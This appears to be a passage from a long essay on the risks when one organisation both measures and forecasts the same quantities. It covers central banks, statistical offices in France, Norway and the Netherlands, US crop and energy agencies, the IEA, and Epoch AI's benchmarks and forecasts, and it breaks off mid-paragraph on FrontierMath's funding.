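The Bank promised to act on all 12 recommendations. It had already begun to replace its data software in early 2023, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The Bank of England's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) reports that the Bank has reduced its obsolete technology and plans to invest over £100 million a year across the organisation until 2028–29. To help pay for this, the Bank is cutting its running costs, and 446 staff are leaving under a voluntary scheme.

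The published forecast used to represent the Monetary Policy Committee's best collective judgement. Now staff propose a forecast, and a majority of the committee must agree that it is a reasonable baseline. Aikman and Barwell (2026), in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*, report that outside experts had discussed whether staff should own the forecast, a question the review left open.

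In January 2026 the Bank published a *Forecast Evaluation Report* on its own record, along with the code for its statistical tests. The staff found that the Bank's forecasts over the past decade had been at least as accurate as the average outside forecast, but had overpredicted unemployment since 2015.

They also found that the Bank's forecasts of growth and the labour market look more accurate against the first official figures than against later, revised ones. The Office for National Statistics compiles these figures, so a likely explanation is that forecasters and statisticians had the same incomplete information at first and made similar mistakes. If one organisation had produced both the forecasts and the figures, the same pattern could suggest that the first figures had been adjusted to match the forecast. Anyone who uses revisions to look for bias in such an organisation should first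 check how often the pattern appears where the jobs are separate.

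## National statistical offices that publish forecasts

Most national statistical offices leave economic forecasting to others. France's INSEE and Statistics Norway are exceptions. Each compiles its country's national accounts, the system of figures that includes GDP, and also forecasts them, so the accuracy of its forecasts depends on figures it produces itself. In the Netherlands, Statistics Netherlands measures the economy and a separate agency, CPB, forecasts it.

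### Why INSEE looks only six months ahead

INSEE, the French statistical office, is part of the economy ministry. Champsaur (1998), in *Relations between Statistical Offices and Governments*, explained that INSEE, which Champsaur then led, forecast no more than six months ahead because decisions the government has yet to take can hardly affect the economy so soon. INSEE could therefore forecast growth without guessing what ministers would do or judging whether their policies would work. The ministry's own forecasting directorate prepared the two-year forecasts, which required such judgements. Champsaur also thought that INSEE should supply data for evaluating policies but refuse to evaluate them itself.

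INSEE still follows roughly the same limit. Its March and September forecasts cover two quarters, and its June and December forecasts cover three, according to INSEE's *Comment se comparent les approches directe et ascendante pour prévoir le PIB* (2025). The count includes the quarter in progress, so the longer forecasts end about six months after publication.

The forecasts cover growth, inflation, jobs and household income, but not the government deficit. Jean-Luc Tavernier, then INSEE's head, told MPs under oath that the institute takes no part in the government's own forecasts, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-Luc Tavernier, directeur général de l’INSEE* (2025). But as a member of the High Council of Public Finances, the French fiscal watchdog, he did see them.

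INSEE's short forecast horizon gives it a reason to stay out of some political arguments. In May 2026 an MP asked Tavernier's successor, Fabrice Lenglart, how high inflation might go over the whole year. INSEE's published forecasts stopped at the end of June, so Lenglart declined to answer and referred the MP to the next edition. But a forecast for half the year almost inevitably implies something about the rest. When the committee's chair asked whether the government's growth forecast of 0.9% was too high, Lenglart replied that it was still possible but had become harder to reach (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Fabrice Lenglart, directeur général de l'INSEE*, 2026).

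### Forecasters and accountants in one institute

INSEE's forecasters work in its short-term outlook department, while its national accountants compile GDP. The forecasters imitate the accountants' method by predicting each component of GDP, such as consumption or factory output, and adding up the results in a simplified version of the accounts.

INSEE's researchers tested how much this approach helps. They built an automatic model that uses business surveys to fill in the missing months of more than 70 indicators, converts the indicators into components of the accounts, and adds them up. They compared it with models that predict GDP growth directly from the same information. The direct models did slightly better early in the quarter, when few indicators were available. But by the day before the first official estimate, the typical error was 0.18 percentage points for the model that copied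 the accounts and 0.26 for the direct models.

This supports the argument that forecasters benefit from knowing how statisticians make the data, but they can learn this without working in the same organisation. INSEE's researchers based their model on GDPNow, which is run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, a bank that does not compile US GDP. Good documentation may provide much of the benefit.

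INSEE's forecasters also can't use everything that goes into the accounts, because some of the data are confidential or arrive too late. This partly separates forecasting from data production, though the purpose is presumably to protect the people and businesses that supply the data. Staff who move between analysis and production weaken any such separation, but Champsaur favoured these moves because they help analysts and statisticians understand and criticise each other's work.

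The forecasts appear in a separate publication, the *Note de conjoncture*. Its tables and charts label forecast figures "Prévision", as in INSEE's *Activité économique* (2026).

Outsiders supervise the data more closely than the forecasts. A 2008 law created the Autorité de la statistique publique to oversee the professional independence and quality of French official statistics. The law does not mention forecasts. Eurostat examines the government deficit figures that INSEE sends it twice a year. Tavernier told MPs that INSEE can have about a hundred points to answer after a Eurostat visit. An INSEE accountant who changed a figure to make a colleague's forecast look more accurate would have to get the change past these checks, at least in the figures on public finances.

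### How INSEE's forecasts compare with its own figures

In June 2025 INSEE forecast growth of 0.2% for the second quarter, and its accounts later showed 0.3%. Its researchers attributed nearly all the difference to a 3.5% jump in industrial output in June, which INSEE measured only after it published the forecast.

On 24 March, INSEE lowered its growth forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.3% to 0.2%, Reuters reported. Five weeks later, INSEE's first estimate was zero growth, which Lenglart blamed mainly on weak construction. On 29 May, INSEE lowered that estimate to −0.1% (Picard 2026, *Le PIB déçoit et le pouvoir d’achat fait du surplace*).

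INSEE published a figure that contradicted its recent forecast, then revised it further from the forecast. If INSEE checked figures harder when they contradicted its forecasts, its revisions would tend to move toward the forecasts instead. One quarter is weak evidence, but outsiders could make the same comparison for many others. INSEE's *Note de révision des résultats détaillés du 1er trimestre 2026* (2026) also lists the sources that changed between the two estimates, which would make uneven checking easier to notice.

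The result of such a comparison depends on which official figure counts as the outcome. INSEE's first estimates of quarterly growth vary less than its later figures, with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points compared with 0.36, so reasonably cautious forecasts tend to look more accurate against the first estimates. This may partly explain why the Bank of England's forecasts also looked better against early figures.

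### The dispute at Statistics Norway

Statistics Norway belongs to the finance ministry and had about 850 employees in 2017, of whom about 80 worked in its research department. The department ran macroeconomic models and published forecasts several years ahead. It also did contract research for the ministry, so it was much closer to policy than Champsaur thought a statistics office should be.

Christensen and Lægreid (2020), in *The Demise of an Agency Director*, describe how Christine Meyer lost her job as director of Statistics Norway over a plan to reorganise the department. Earlier directors had all been macroeconomists, most with long careers at the office. Meyer, who took over in 2015, was a management professor from outside.

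In August 2016 the office's leadership asked a committee of eight, including five economics professors, to review the office's research. In its January 2017 report, the committee supported keeping research in the office because the work helped the statistics divisions and informed economic policy. But it proposed cutting the department to 25–35 researchers, who would have to publish in leading international journals, and moving the others to the statistics divisions. The professors considered the department's macroeconomic models weak and out of date, though few of the office's economists agreed.

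Meyer adopted the plan. The finance minister, Siv Jensen, accepted that the office needed modernising, but argued that the plan would damage its "societal mission", meaning the applied analysis that the government and others relied on. The national organisations of unions and employers, which also used this analysis, shared the concern. The office's own unions thought the committee had been biased against the existing models.

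The ministry expressed concerns in January 2017 and the office's board had reservations in April, but Meyer continued. In October it emerged that about 25 researchers would have to move, according to the Norwegian business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv (2017). Meyer offered to keep 40 in the department, but the offer came too late. Jensen announced on 10 November that she no longer trusted Meyer, who agreed to leave two days later.

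Meyer saw this as political interference. One of the researchers due to move, Erling Holmøy, had calculated the future cost of immigration, and Jensen, the minister, led a party that wanted less immigration. Meyer claimed that Jensen had opposed the reorganisation because of Holmøy's transfer, which Jensen denied. A parliamentary hearing in January 2018 produced no written evidence for Meyer's claim, according to the Nordic Labour Journal's *2018*. Parliament later voted 54–49 for a report that criticised Jensen's handling of the matter. Christensen and Lægreid conclude that Jensen had the authority to intervene, but that the ministry's early warnings were not very clear.

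The dispute points to a risk other than bias when one office produces both statistics and forecasts. The ministry depended on the office's models, so it had a strong interest in how the director organised the staff. The minister would have had less reason to get involved if the office had only produced statistics. Neither side claimed that forecasting had biased the statistics, or proposed moving forecasting elsewhere to protect them.

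### What the Statistics Act settled

In September 2016, before the dispute became public, the government had appointed a commission to write a new statistics law. A 2013–2015 European review of Norwegian statistics had also contributed to the reform, according to Lund, who coordinated a later review for Statistics Norway. During the dispute, Jensen asked the commission to consider the societal mission as well. The commission concluded that the ministry should decide what the office does and let the office decide how to do it.

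Norway's parliament passed a new Statistics Act in 2019, and all of it was in force by January 2021. The Ministry of Finance's *A new law on statistics to meet current needs* (2019) describes the government's bill. Under the bill, Statistics Norway continues to do both statistics and research, a combination the ministry acknowledges is uncommon. The head of the office may not take instructions on methods, standards or release times, and the office's professional independence also covers research and analysis. An advisory committee replaces the board and reports each year on whether the office is performing both tasks.

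A minister therefore can't tell the forecasters which growth figure to publish, and a director can't abolish research to concentrate on statistics. The law would probably not have protected Meyer, because a deep cut to the research department can be seen as either reorganising the work or stopping some of it, and the ministry would have said it was stopping some of it.

### The Dutch division of labour

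The Dutch agency CPB dates from just after the Second World War and provides the economic forecast behind the annual Dutch budget, according to *The world's oldest fiscal watchdog* (Bos and Teulings, 2012). Its full Dutch name means Central Planning Bureau, although it forecasts and analyses rather than plans. CPB is separate from the statistical office but is part of the economy ministry.

CPB's main protection is a set of rules from the prime minister, the Staatscourant's *Aanwijzingen voor de Planbureaus* (2012). Ministers may not give CPB instructions on its research methods or the content of its reports. A committee whose members do not work for the minister supervises the quality and relevance of its work. The government budget must fund at least 80% of the work, and the stable part of that money does not depend on particular commissions. CPB may not accept requests from companies.

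The minister still controls CPB's staff and budget and can require it to include certain tasks in its yearly programme. CPB must publish its results unless the request was confidential. A political party can ask CPB to calculate the effects of its proposals and keep the results private if it dislikes them, so the published analyses may make parties' proposals look better than the full set would. Ministries have less control over timing. According to CPB's *How we operate*, CPB publishes studies requested by ministries within 20 days of finishing them, and a ministry that wants a delay must give its reasons to CPB's director.

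These rules are weaker than a law because a later government could change them without parliament. A bill to implement new EU budget rules would bar the economy minister from instructing CPB on its budget-related tasks. The lower house passed it and sent it to the Senate in September 2025 (Tweede Kamer's *Implementatiewet herziene Europese begrotingsregels*, 2025).

CPB scores its own forecasts, but against figures from Statistics Netherlands. For 1991–2020, it found no large systematic error in its forecasts of GDP growth. Forecasts made more than a year and a half ahead missed by an average of 1.3 percentage points, and those for the current year by 0.6 points. Like the Bank of England's, the current-year forecasts looked more accurate against preliminary figures than against final ones.

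Separation can also make scoring forecasts harder. In 1999 Statistics Netherlands changed many definitions in the national accounts and published no figures for 1998 and 1999 on the old basis. CPB had made its forecasts using the old definitions, so it could not compare them cleanly with the results. An office that also forecast might have continued the old series a little longer to score its own forecasts.

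### Access, approval and scoring

The three countries divide control over data and forecasts as follows.

| | France | Norway | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls access to detailed data | INSEE, with a confidentiality committee | Statistics Norway | Statistics Netherlands |
| Approves the data | INSEE's head | Statistics Norway's head | Statistics Netherlands' head |
| Approves the forecasts | INSEE | Statistics Norway | CPB's director |
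| Supplies the figures for scoring | INSEE | Statistics Norway | Statistics Netherlands |

In France and Norway, forecasters at the national statistical office may have an advantage over outside forecasters who need the office's permission to use detailed data. Norway's law reduces this advantage by letting research institutes and public bodies apply for access. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Regulations relating to the Statistics Act* (2020) specifically include the central bank, which makes its own forecasts.

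Anyone can score the published forecasts in all three countries, but in France and Norway they have to use the forecaster's own GDP figures. In the Netherlands, CPB does not produce the GDP figures, although it still does most of the evaluation of its own forecasts. Outside researchers also assess Dutch forecasts, and *Voorspellers onderschatten cycliciteit economie* (2017) cites earlier work that found little difference between institutions in how accurately they predicted GDP growth.

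### Does either arrangement produce better data?

There is no good evidence that publishing forecasts makes a statistical office's data less reliable. The most useful comparison comes from the French economic research institute OFCE (2018), which measured how much 37 countries had revised their first figures for annual growth. France, whose statistical office publishes forecasts, had the eighth-smallest revisions, averaging 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.82 for Spain. Among euro countries, only Portugal and Austria had smaller revisions than France. The Netherlands, where a separate agency makes the forecasts, had larger ones.

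A statistical office can evidently publish forecasts and still produce fairly stable data. But OFCE did not test whether forecasting made any difference. Small revisions are also an imperfect sign of quality, because an office could keep them small by ignoring new information. INSEE has also made large revisions since then, such as raising its estimate of 2023 growth from 0.9% to 1.4%.

Countries also differ in how quickly they publish and how good their sources are, which could easily outweigh any effect of in-house forecasting. A better test would compare one office before and after it started or stopped forecasting, but France, Norway and the Netherlands have all kept their arrangements for decades.

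## Crop and energy agencies that measure and forecast the same quantities

The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), a branch of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), forecasts the corn harvest every month from August to November, and in January it publishes an estimate of what farmers actually harvested. Traders bet heavily on these numbers, so anyone who sees one early can profit from it.

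The US Energy Information Administration and the International Energy Agency also measure and forecast a single subject in which companies and governments have a lot at stake. In this respect, all three agencies resemble AI trend groups more than a national statistical office does.

### The cotton leak of 1905

In the early 1900s, the Department of Agriculture's crop reports could move cotton prices immediately. The chief statistician, John Hyde, was responsible for the estimates but left much of the work to a deputy, E. S. Holmes. According to the department's official history, *The Story of U.S. Agricultural Estimates* (1969), Holmes gave advance figures to a New York cotton speculator, Louis Van Riper, and manipulated reports to suit their trades. The two reportedly made several hundred thousand dollars.

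After rumours of leaks, the department began locking the rooms while staff finished the estimates. Holmes then used a window shade to signal to an accomplice outside. One position meant the report matched what Holmes had already told Van Riper, another meant "sell", and a third meant the report was even better than expected.

In June 1905 the figures changed late, and Van Riper did not hear about the change. He lost $20,000–30,000 and complained to a cotton growers' association that the report was false. The department investigated, removed Holmes and published a corrected report. Holmes eventually paid a $5,000 fine. Investigators cleared Hyde, but he resigned.

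Hyde's temporary replacement, Willet Hays, had little experience estimating crops and asked four colleagues to help settle the final figures. This committee became the Crop Reporting Board. By 1907 its members changed every month, and each made a separate estimate before the group discussed them. Field agents' reports on the crops that speculators traded stayed sealed in the agriculture secretary's safe until the morning of release. Agents more than 500 miles away telegraphed theirs in code.

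The locked room made leaks harder, and the board made it harder for one person to alter a figure. In 1909 Congress also made it a crime for officials to leak crop information, trade on it before release or knowingly issue false figures. An earlier bill had failed after House members objected to wording that covered Congress. The official history reports no leaks from the board in its first 61 years, though some may have gone undiscovered.

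People with an interest in cotton prices could also influence the figures openly. A 1912 law required the July report to show the acres of cotton still in cultivation, while reports on other crops showed the acres planted. The law's supporters thought that reporting the larger planted figure depressed prices. The new definition confused farmers, whose answers mixed the two measures, and researchers could no longer properly add cotton acreage to that of other crops. Congress did not change the rule until 1958. Secrecy before release could not have prevented this, because the pressure affected what the statisticians measured.

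### How the lock-up works now

Around the start of each month in the main growing season, NASS asks a sample of farmers what yields they expect. It also sends staff to sampled fields to count and measure the plants. Its field offices analyse the results and send encrypted estimates to Washington.

Nobody decrypts them until the work area is secure. According to NASS's *Questions and Answers about Statistical Reporting Procedures*, the secure area has a guard at its only entrance, alarmed doors, no telephone or internet connections, and window shades with tamper-resistant seals. People who enter must stay until the report is public.

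The journalist Roger Bernard watched the Agricultural Statistics Board, the present form of the 1905 committee, at work in 2007. In *Under Lock And Key*, he writes that each member studies the evidence alone and recommends a number. The group then agrees on a national figure, for which the sample is largest, and adjusts the state figures to fit.

NASS passes its production figures to the World Agricultural Outlook Board, which works on another floor of the same locked area. The Outlook Board's analysts chair committees from several parts of the department, as USDA's *FAQs and Resources* explains. Together they forecast supply, use and prices for the monthly *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates*. Their forecasts for each crop have to balance:

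opening stocks + production + imports = domestic use + exports + closing stocks

Suppose the committees expect 2 billion bushels of corn in opening stocks, production of 16 billion and no imports. They might forecast domestic use of 13 billion, exports of 3 billion and closing stocks of 2 billion. If NASS then estimates production at 15.5 billion, the committees have to cut their forecasts of use, exports or closing stocks by a total of half a billion bushels, and probably raise their price forecast. They spend about two weeks working towards a consensus, according to the department's Economic Research Service (ERS), but can't finish until they have NASS's figure.

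Both reports come out at noon Washington time. The agriculture secretary first sees the crop report shortly before release, when entering the locked area to sign it. NASS says that nobody changes the report after the secretary's briefing. White House officials, by contrast, receive the monthly jobs figures the afternoon before they are released.

The lock-up lets in-house forecasters use new data before their rivals can, while preventing them from profiting from it or sharing it. Britain's Office for National Statistics still makes exceptions to its ban on early access, mostly for official forecasters. The American procedure is fairer to outsiders because the official forecast and the data behind it appear together. It works because the Outlook Board can finish its forecast in a few hours. A central bank that needs weeks to prepare a forecast could not realistically isolate its economists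 for that long.

News agencies also used to get the reports inside the lock-up, about 90 minutes before release. They could not send anything until noon, but they then had high-speed lines to send it on. The public had to wait about two seconds for the department's website. USDA (2018) found signs of trading worth millions of dollars in the first second or two, before anyone could have read the public version. The department inferred that traders were paying the news agencies for faster data, and it ended the agencies' early access that August.

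### Did the forecasts cling to earlier numbers?

If a forecaster uses all the available information, the latest change in a forecast should not help anyone predict the next one. For example, if the corn forecast usually rises in October after rising in September, the September increases were probably too small.

Isengildina, Irwin and Good (2006), in *Are Revisions to USDA Crop Production Forecasts Smoothed?*, used this idea, which comes from the economist William Nordhaus, to test corn and soybean forecasts from 1970 to 2004. They measured each revision as:

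revision = 100 × ln(this month's forecast ÷ last month's forecast)

For small changes this is nearly the same as the percentage change. A regression then estimated how strongly each revision predicted the next:

next revision = constant + α × this revision + error

If α is zero, the latest revision does not help to predict the next. A positive α means the forecasts are "smoothed", because forecasters incorporate news too slowly. A negative α means forecasters overreact and then have to revise in the opposite direction.

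The forecasts were smoothed, especially for corn. An upward revision to the corn forecast was followed by another 79% of the time, and a downward revision was followed by another 56% of the time. For soybeans, the figure was 66% in both directions. Correlations between consecutive revisions ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 for corn and from 0.14 to 0.26 for soybeans.

*Do Big Crops Get Bigger and Small Crops Get Smaller?*, a follow-up by Isengildina, Irwin and Good, covered forecasts of yield per acre from 1970 to 2010. Its largest estimate of α was 0.60, for corn revisions in October and November. At that value, if NASS raised its corn forecast by 2% in October, an outsider could expect it to raise the forecast by another 1.2% in November, or about 190 million bushels on a harvest of 16 billion.

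Smoothing made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. In *Are Revisions to USDA Crop Production Forecasts Smoothed?*, a conference version with slightly fewer years of data, Isengildina, Irwin and Good (2004) calculated that correcting for smoothing could reduce the typical error, averaged over the months, by up to 13% for corn and 3% for soybeans. These are upper limits because the calculation used data from the whole period to set the size of the correction, while a forecaster at the time would have had to estimate it from past years alone.

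### Why the forecasts moved slowly

Smoothing could mean that officials were defending their earlier numbers, perhaps to look consistent or to avoid alarming the markets with a large change. But NASS says it makes a new forecast each month and does not start from the old one.

For *Do Big Crops Get Bigger and Small Crops Get Smaller?*, Isengildina-Massa, Irwin and Good (2007) interviewed the officials responsible for the forecasts, who firmly rejected the idea that analysts smoothed them on purpose. The interviews pointed to two other causes: farmers tend to be cautious about their own yields, and the method for turning early plant counts into yields did not account for current growing conditions. The officials' denial is weak evidence by itself, because people who stay too close to an earlier number may not notice or admit that they are doing so.

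A later study gives their account some independent support. In *Information rigidities in USDA crop production forecasts*, Goyal and Adjemian (2023) applied a newer test to corn, soybeans and wheat. They found no significant evidence of deliberate smoothing and concluded that crop information was too costly or too noisy. According to *Information Rigidities in USDA Production Forecasts*, a summary by the American association of agricultural economists (AAEA), production forecasts gave previous information a weight of 20–50%.

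Suppose the weight is 40%, last month's forecast was 180 bushels an acre, and new evidence points to 170. The new forecast is:

0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 170 = 174

If the evidence still points to 170 a month later, the next forecast is 0.4 × 174 + 0.6 × 170 = 171.6. Outsiders see two cuts after only one piece of bad news.

Revisions to an average of many people's judgements can be predictable. Each farmer knows mainly about nearby fields and may sensibly hesitate to report a disaster, so the average of thousands of reports changes slowly. Noisy data would not make a single, perfectly rational forecaster's revisions predictable, because that forecaster would already have allowed for the noise.

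The weather might also explain some of the pattern. NASS assumes normal weather for the rest of the season, so if a good August tends to precede a good September, its forecasts will rise twice even if no one deliberately kept the new forecast close to the earlier one.

Traders have a saying that big crops get bigger and small crops get smaller. Isengildina-Massa and colleagues sorted years by the final harvest and found that the August forecasts were about 6–7% too high in years with small crops and 5–6% too low in years with big ones. Even good forecasts can show this pattern, because nobody knows the final harvest in August, and years that end with a surprisingly large crop will usually be years in which the forecast was too low. When Isengildina and colleagues used only information available at the time, the size of the crop mostly did not help to predict revisions.

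The research therefore shows that earlier information influenced the forecasts too much, but it does not show that anyone was protecting a published number. It also provides little evidence on whether forecasts biased the measurements. The January estimate comes from a survey in which farmers report what they harvested, and for both crops it tended to move further in the same direction as the November revision. An office that wanted to defend its earlier forecasts would have moved the estimate back toward them, although a small adjustment of that kind could have gone unnoticed.

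Outsiders could run all these tests because the department keeps every monthly forecast on record. Its Economic Research Service helped fund the 2004 and 2007 papers. Traders also seem to have learned about the smoothing, since research summarised in Virginia Tech's *How Accurate and Reliable are USDA Production Forecasts?* found that they allow for it when they form price expectations.

### An error the lock-up did not catch

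On 23 October 2026, NASS corrected its September corn estimates. It had made a processing error in the acreage weights, which affected its yield estimates for Kansas and Nebraska, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *After Rare USDA Correction, Corn Growers Question Crop Data Reliability* (2026). The American Farm Bureau Federation's *Crop Report Revisions Highlight Importance of Accurate Estimates* (2026) reports that the correction followed concerns about the gap between the September and October estimates.

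Weights matter because a state's yield is an average across areas of different sizes. If one area yields 200 bushels an acre on 3 million acres and another yields 100 on 1 million, the correct average is 175. Swapping the weights gives 125, even though both yields are right.

NASS left its October forecast unchanged, at 181.2 bushels an acre and 16.034 billion bushels in total. If NASS had produced the October figure by adjusting the September one, the September error would have been more likely to persist. But the wrong figure had still been public for weeks. The lock-up may make such errors harder to catch because it keeps out everyone who is not working on the report, including people who might have noticed that the figures for two states looked odd.

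### The trade forecast that lost its explanation

The lock-up protects the crop figures, but other USDA forecasts have had less protection. The department's economists publish a quarterly outlook for farm exports and imports. In May 2025 the department delayed the outlook and removed the economists' written analysis. Clayton (2025) reports in *USDA Delayed Release of Trade Report* that Politico attributed this to the forecast of a wider trade deficit.

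The outlook forecast a record deficit of $49.5 billion, which contradicted the White House's public statements on trade. According to E&E News' *USDA report projects small decrease in farm trade deficit*, the next edition, in August, lowered the forecast to $47 billion and again left out the analysis that had accompanied the numbers for decades. In IPM Newsroom's *A USDA trade report no longer explains its data*, a spokesperson said the department was constantly reviewing reports that the law does not require.

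The unwelcome forecast still appeared, so the pressure seems to have affected the timing and the explanation more than the number. But without the explanation, readers cannot tell whether the economists expect weaker exports because of tariffs, a strong dollar or a good harvest in Brazil, and they have less to check when the forecast turns out wrong.

### Legal protection for energy forecasts

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), part of the Department of Energy, collects data on energy production, use, stocks and prices. It also publishes a monthly short-term forecast and the *Annual Energy Outlook*, which covers the coming decades.

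The Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 protects both the EIA's measurement and its forecasting. The Administrator, who heads the EIA, does not need approval from anyone else in the department to collect or analyse information, and does not need any other federal official to approve "the substance of any statistical or forecasting technical reports" before the EIA publishes them. The UN's principles for official statistics do not mention forecasts, but this clause gives forecasts the same protection as data.

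The clause does not protect the EIA's budget, its staff or the Administrator's job. The president appoints the Administrator with the Senate's approval, and Congress sets the agency's budget. In 2025, as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, the EIA lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees and cancelled that year's *International Energy Outlook* because it no longer had enough people to write it.

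The EIA's long-term projections come from the National Energy Modeling System, a set of linked models of energy supply, energy demand and the economy. The agency publishes documentation for each part, including equations and assumptions, so an outsider who thinks a projection of solar power is too low can check the assumed cost of a new solar plant. The main projection, called the Reference case, generally assumes that existing laws stay in force, so it is not a pure forecast.

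The EIA nevertheless compares old Reference cases with what happened. Its retrospective reviews cover many past editions and use a simple measure of error:

percentage error = 100 × |projected value − actual value| ÷ actual value

If an edition projected a gas price of $6 and the actual price was $4, the error is 50%. The reviews average these errors across editions and also report how often the projections were too high, which shows whether they tended to be too high or too low.

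The errors have been far larger for natural gas prices than for total energy use. Total use changes slowly, and an overestimate for one fuel can offset an underestimate for another. The US shale gas boom made years of gas price projections much too high. An average across all quantities would hide this difference.

The EIA, like NASS, mostly scores its forecasts against its own data. This matters more for quantities such as total energy use, which only the EIA measures in full, than for prices, which outsiders can check in the market.

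### The International Energy Agency and solar power

Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the oil crisis, and its member governments fund it. The IEA compiles energy statistics from around the world, and its annual *World Energy Outlook* presents several scenarios for future energy use.

For years the main scenario badly underestimated solar power. Successive editions projected that yearly installations would level off, but installations kept growing. The world added less than 20 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010 and more than 500 gigawatts in 2024.

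The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main one shows what would follow from policies that governments have adopted or announced, and governments later did more. Critics answer that investors and ministers treat it as a forecast anyway. They also argue that the models underestimated how fast solar panel prices would fall and how fast manufacturers could expand.

The IEA's defence is reasonable for one edition but less convincing for a long series of misses in the same direction. New policies explain part of the growth, but an assumption about the cost of solar panels can be wrong even if no government changes its policy. The agency could separate the two causes by rerunning an old scenario with the policies that governments later adopted.

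Suppose the original scenario showed 50 gigawatts of installations in some year, the new run shows 70, and the world installed 100. New policies would account for 20 gigawatts of the error and the model for the other 30. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility already divides its errors in a similar way.

The record of past installations showed the growth clearly, so the misses did not result from faulty statistics. Critics made their case by plotting that record against the old scenarios. An organisation can evidently publish good data for years without learning enough from them when it makes projections.

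### US pressure over the scenarios

In 2020, the IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario, which counted only measures already in force, from its *World Energy Outlook*. The usual baseline then became the Stated Policies Scenario, which also counts some policies that governments have announced but not yet enacted. In recent editions, this scenario showed world oil demand peaking around 2030.

US Republican politicians accused the International Energy Agency (IEA) of promoting a move away from fossil fuels. In July 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the country would either reform the IEA or leave it. The US is one of the agency's largest funders, so its departure could hurt the agency's finances as well as its prestige.

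That November the IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario, in which oil demand keeps rising to about 113 million barrels a day in 2050. The United States was still a member when the report came out.

The IEA presents the restored scenario as one of several possible futures and does not call any of them a forecast. It also kept the Stated Policies Scenario and a scenario in which the world reaches net-zero emissions. Critics saw bringing the scenario back as a concession to Washington and thought it assumed implausibly slow growth in electric cars and other clean technology.

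A scenario based only on existing measures is legitimate, and the IEA had published one for years before the dispute. The timing still suggests that US pressure played a part, but not how much. The agency would be in a stronger position if it had published rules for adding and dropping scenarios before a funder demanded a particular one.

The public dispute was about scenarios, and the US complaints did not focus on the agency's figures for past energy use. Those figures would be harder to distort without being noticed, because many come from national governments, which can check them against their own records.

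But a funder who wants a different message may not need to change the data. A forecast that oil demand will soon peak and a forecast that it will keep rising can both start from the same record of past demand. Similarly, the funder of an AI trend group could ask for an extra scenario in which progress slows down, without changing any benchmark scores.

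## Epoch AI

Epoch AI has combined data and forecasts since it started in 2022. In its founding announcement, it said it aimed to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive and to help build a field of AI forecasting. Its forecasts now also cover AI's effects on the economy and society, according to its *For press* page.

No law protects Epoch AI's independence or restricts who sees its figures early, so outsiders depend on the rules it sets for itself.

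### What Epoch AI measures

Besides AI models and chips, Epoch AI's databases cover data centres and the finances of AI companies. Its staff use them to estimate trends. For example, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter about the organisation's work. At that rate, the doubling time is:

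12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 9 months

FrontierMath, the best known of Epoch AI's own benchmarks, is a set of original mathematics problems. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. For each problem, a model has to submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. In its original form, the index gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, chosen to fit this formula as closely as possible:

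expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on a common scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scale lets Epoch AI compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, but the results depend partly on which benchmarks it includes.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although Lee had first put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry had just changed the index to a Bayesian method, which can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Epoch AI reported that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on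 average. Either the new method or newer test results could explain Astra's three-point rise. The UK's Code of Practice would require a producer of official statistics to tell users which of them caused it.

### Recent forecasts and the people behind them

A recent report by Jason Li estimates how many AI agents, or AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could run at once on the chips shipped through 2027. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Li's estimate is 30–170 million if the agents use the most advanced models. Working around the clock, they would supply as many hours as 140–720 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, there could be almost 2 billion agents.

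This is a projection, because Li calculates how many agents the chips could support and leaves open whether anyone will want that many. Li did not produce the estimate of computing capacity described above, but works for the same organisation as the people who did.

The separation is weaker in Epoch AI's research on cyberattacks. Its researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, security fixes that had not yet reached users of the Firefox browser. The model used the fixes to find the underlying weaknesses and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, but it did not succeed with Chrome. Epoch AI then forecast that such attacks would increase as more capable downloadable models came out. The same organisation therefore produced both the evidence and the forecast. The forecast has no number or date, so nobody can score it precisely.

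In May 2025, another Epoch AI researcher predicted that the best FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. This resembles an INSEE forecast of French growth, because the forecaster's own organisation would produce the figure used to check the prediction.

### Marking personal opinion

Epoch AI publishes its data in online databases and short pieces called Data Insights, and its longer research in papers and reports. A separate newsletter, Gradient Updates, contains more opinionated writing. Its posts have carried a note that they represent their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch AI's.

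Epoch AI takes no position on AI policy, but its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation encourages its staff to offer personal opinions.

The disclaimer identifies whose forecast it is, but does not stop the author from seeing data early or helping to produce it. Labeling some forecasts as personal also does not keep all forecasts separate from data. Epoch AI published the forecast about cyberattacks as its own view, using "we", in the newsletter that announces its measurements.

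### What OpenAI bought

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote its problems had signed secrecy agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

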